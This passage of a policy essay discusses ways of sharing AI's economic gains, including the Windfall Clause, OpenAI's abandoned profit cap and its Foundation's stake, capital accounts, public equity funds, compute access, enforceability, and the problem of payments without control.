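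The first threshold is currently about $120 billion in annual profits. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) links to a report that puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in November. Even with no costs, OpenAI would make less than half the profit needed to reach the threshold. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has already passed it, with reported net income of about $132 billion for 2025, earned largely from advertising. On that figure, Alphabet would owe 1% of the $12 billion above the threshold, or $120 million. The actual amount would be somewhat higher because the clause counts profits before tax.

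The clause depends on how rich a company is rather than how advanced its AI is. It might do a lot for poor people if AI produced enormous profits, but it wouldn't do much to limit the concentration of power in the years before that.

### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a commitment of this kind in 2019. It needed investors, so its nonprofit set up a commercial business but limited what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Later investors accepted lower limits, and the nonprofit would get everything beyond those limits.

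OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring. Altman had argued in May that a cap made sense when a single AGI project might dominate, but not when there were many good ones. Competition makes a windfall less likely, but a cap costs investors nothing if there is no windfall. Money was probably a bigger reason. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had made part of a very large investment depend on the restructuring.

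In exchange, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the shares, and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Whether this was a good trade depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. As a simplified example, if investors had put in $10 billion under a 100-fold cap and nobody else had a claim, they would have received the first $1 trillion that OpenAI paid out.

| Total OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
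|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus any extra shares |

The stake is better for the charity if AI turns out to be only a very good business, but the cap would have been much better in the extreme case it was designed for.

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The stake is probably worth more now. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in June, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported a value of $1.25 trillion in November. At that price, 26% of the company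 would be worth $325 billion, though sales of new shares have probably reduced the Foundation's percentage.

These are estimates of what someone might pay, not cash. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion but lowered its target when investors showed less interest than expected.

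The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of what it held at the end of the year. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, but if it were, it would have to spend more than $8 billion a year. It also can't easily sell shares in an unlisted company, so slow spending doesn't prove bad faith. But the public has so far received very little of the wealth that OpenAI says is for the public's benefit.

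The people who were supposed to gain from the cap could not stop its removal. The nonprofit's directors could give it up on humanity's behalf, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over the restructuring instead of suing to stop it. Anyone relying on a similar promise should want the company to need a third party's consent before changing it.

### Capital accounts and public funds

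No leading developer appears to have signed the Windfall Clause. More recent proposals mostly rely on governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei thinks AI may permanently reduce the demand for human work. If it does, he would consider a universal basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. He adds that "Universal capital accounts offer another vehicle", but doesn't say how they would work.

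A capital account is an investment account in one person's name. Its owner gets a return even if AI takes over their job, and a government can't cut that return as easily as it can cut a benefit. Amodei leaves open who would pay into the accounts, what they would invest in, and when people could sell. If people could sell immediately, for example, many poor families would have to, and the rich would soon own the shares again.

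The United States has started something similar for reasons unrelated to AI. A 2025 law gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 an account with $1,000 invested in a fund of American shares. If AI developers made up 10% of the fund, each child would start with $100 of their shares. Paying every American $20,000 a year from a 4% return would take $500,000 per account, or about $170 trillion in total, more than the world produces in a year. Capital accounts could therefore replace most people's wages only if AI made the economy much richer.

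A public equity fund would instead own shares on behalf of everyone. Norway invests its oil revenue this way, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a similar fund. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a version for AI in which each person would also get a vote they couldn't sell. This would share control as well as money, but at Anthropic's expected value of $1.5 trillion, buying 10% would cost $150 billion, and the founders would still hold most of the votes. Boards can also fight off an unwanted buyer with a "poison pill", which lets other shareholders buy new shares cheaply once someone acquires, say, 10% or 15%.

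A government could get shares more cheaply by demanding them in return for contracts, land or electricity. President Trump's idea of the government part-owning AI companies might work this way, and his administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. State-owned investors from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have also invested in frontier developers. But they invest for their own states, so most of the benefit is going to countries that already had money to spare. No country appears to have created a fund mainly to give ordinary people a share of frontier AI companies.

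### Access and computing power for other countries

Altman repeated his case for wide access in June 2026, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Selling subscriptions around the world distributes AI widely, but it doesn't guarantee that users will keep their access. The American order of that same month cut off Anthropic's foreign users.

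Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also help AI's economic benefits spread faster, for example by agreeing on common rules for approving new medicines, which could help developing countries too. Access would depend on staying in the coalition. This would pressure governments to meet its standards, including a ban on using AI for repression. However, people living under the worst governments would get the least.

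The coalition doesn't exist yet. Governments have done more to share the gains within their own countries. For example, an American pilot programme has given scientists access to computing power since 2024, with contributions from AI companies.

Another of Amodei's proposals is narrower and could be easier to enforce. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to use AI at least as capable as the AI being used against them. A judge could check whether the government had complied, which is impossible with a general promise of wide access. The right would also reduce the state's power over individuals, which payments barely affect. The right would be hard to apply if the government was using a secret model.

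A country that wants to be independent of the leader needs chips on its own soil and a model it can lawfully run. The model can be an open-weight one, though it would be some months behind the leader's. But chips that run hospital software can also train new models, so sharing a lot of computing power could create more frontier developers, and so more racing, unless the recipients accepted the same limits on training as everyone else.

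### Whether anyone could make a company pay

Under the Windfall Clause, the distributors could sue the company because they would be the other party to the contract. Even a one-sided promise to a charity can be binding in the United States. California and New York require that somebody acted because of the promise, but setting up an organisation to receive the money should be enough. The intended recipients generally couldn't sue, so they would need distributors willing to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company should pay the distributors' legal costs and let them use any AI that might help the company win in court.

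A company could also try to hide its profits. It might assign them to a subsidiary, but the clause could count every subsidiary's profits. It might pay shareholders first, but directors can't lawfully pay dividends with money the company owes. It might sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit.

Spending is harder to deal with. If the company earning 2% of world output spent half its profits on research, it would owe $10.8 billion instead of $250.8 billion. Each dollar of research would save it 20 cents in donations, so the clause would in effect subsidise the work that keeps it ahead. A company that kept its best model for itself and used it to gain influence might never report a windfall.

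Taxes have some of the same problems. The International Growth Centre (2025) advises that windfall taxes on mining and oil companies need strong safeguards against avoidance, especially when prices are rising. But a tax authority can demand records and seize assets, which a charity can't. *Democratising AI* (2023) notes a concern that even taxes may not be enough if a few AI labs monopolise huge profits. O'Keefe and colleagues wouldn't mind if a good tax replaced their clause, but they point out that a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. A contract with international distributors is therefore most useful to people outside the United States.

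Shareholders might object that directors had no right to give away so much. American courts usually accept corporate donations that could plausibly help the company, for example by attracting staff, and they judge the decision by what directors knew at the time. In *The Windfall Clause*, an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) compare such a commitment to a grant of stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when it was worth about $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them, but that didn't make the original grant improper.

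O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. It would then owe $488 billion a year, but after allowing for the long wait and the low odds, they put the cost of the promise in 2019 at only about $650 million. The argument that the promise costs little has become weaker as AI has improved. If the payments started in ten years and the company had a 10% chance of owing them, the same method would give a cost of about $170 billion. Shareholders could more plausibly call that reckless, although directors of a public benefit corporation would have a better defence than most. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as a windfall became more likely. OpenAI's decision to abandon its cap on investors' returns fits that prediction.

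These legal arguments wouldn't matter to a company with a decisive lead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company rich enough to owe the money might be able to bribe or threaten the people meant to collect it. Companies often share because they are afraid of what will happen if they don't. Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made so much money during the development of the atomic bomb that it worried about criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

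A company that could overrule governments wouldn't have Union Minière's fears. It might still pay out of conviction, or because its employees insisted, but nobody could force it to. Outsiders are better off holding assets than relying on promises. Shares are safer than a promise of profits, and a data centre in their own country is safer than a promise of remote access, though a company or country with a decisive advantage could probably take those assets too.

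### Money without a say

The Congolese had no say in whether to accept the cheque, and this lack of control is the most serious objection to sharing AI's gains in general. People might receive generous payments and still have no influence over what the AI does, who may use it, or whether the payments continue. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause distributes profits but not control. If a company donated shares instead of cash, those shares would carry no votes. Anthropic's founders would likewise keep their votes after making the donations they have pledged.

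Payments could even leave people with less influence than they have now. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need tax revenue, and employers listen to workers partly because workers can strike. If AI did most of the work, neither would have as much reason to listen. Oil-producing countries provide some evidence for this. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their relative democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points, and by about 20 points among the larger producers.

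A government with less oil money probably has to bargain more with its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil money doesn't have to corrupt a country whose citizens already have strong rights. For AI, this is a reason to settle who makes the decisions before the profits arrive.

Sharing could also give executives more power. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI companies and could intensify the race. An executive who could choose which causes got $250 billion a year would have another reason to want to win. The clause should therefore leave the choice entirely to independent distributors.

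Supporters of sharing reply that it makes the race itself safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race. If the winner has to give money to causes that its rivals also care about, losing isn't as bad, so companies have less reason to cut corners. The effect is the same as lowering the enmity between them:

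effective enmity = enmity × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* × *w*)

Here *p* is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and *w* is how much the companies dislike the donations, from 0 (they value donated money as much as money they keep) to 1 (they think donated money is worthless).

In the original model, a lead of 0.3 and full enmity give a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner must give away half of the prize, and companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents (so *w* is 0.4), effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 48%. The leader's prize is worth only 80% as much, but its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.38 because it is much more likely to survive.

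The rates in the Windfall Clause would have a much smaller effect. A company earning 2% of world output would give away about 10% of its profits, which would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 30% to 32%. If the companies thought the donations were worthless, even a very large pledge would have no effect. To slow a race, companies would have to pledge much more than O'Keefe and colleagues suggested, and pledge it to causes their rivals value.

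A careful developer that signed the clause alone might lose investors to competitors that hadn't. Bova and colleagues would avoid this by making the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed. They find that companies would rarely want to withdraw, even after learning who was ahead. But this finding applies only to companies that are still racing. The model assumes that the winner pays, so it doesn't show whether a company that had already won would keep its word.

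Sharing can also give outsiders a stake in a careful leader's success. Countries that expect to benefit have less reason to start a rival project, steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Barnett and Scher suggest that benefit sharing might help countries that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects agree to restrict dangerous ones instead. This would work only if the countries believed the promise to share, so some benefits would have to arrive early.

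These are good reasons to share, but they don't answer the objection about control. A stake in the leader's success can make outsiders less willing to restrain it. If the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee halted a profitable model, the decision would reduce the value of the Foundation's own shares. A government that paid pensions out of one developer's dividends would be reluctant to fine that developer. A public fund could avoid favouring the leader by owning the same percentage of every frontier developer, but it would still profit if they all went too fast. The people who decide whether a model is safe should therefore not collect or spend the dividends.
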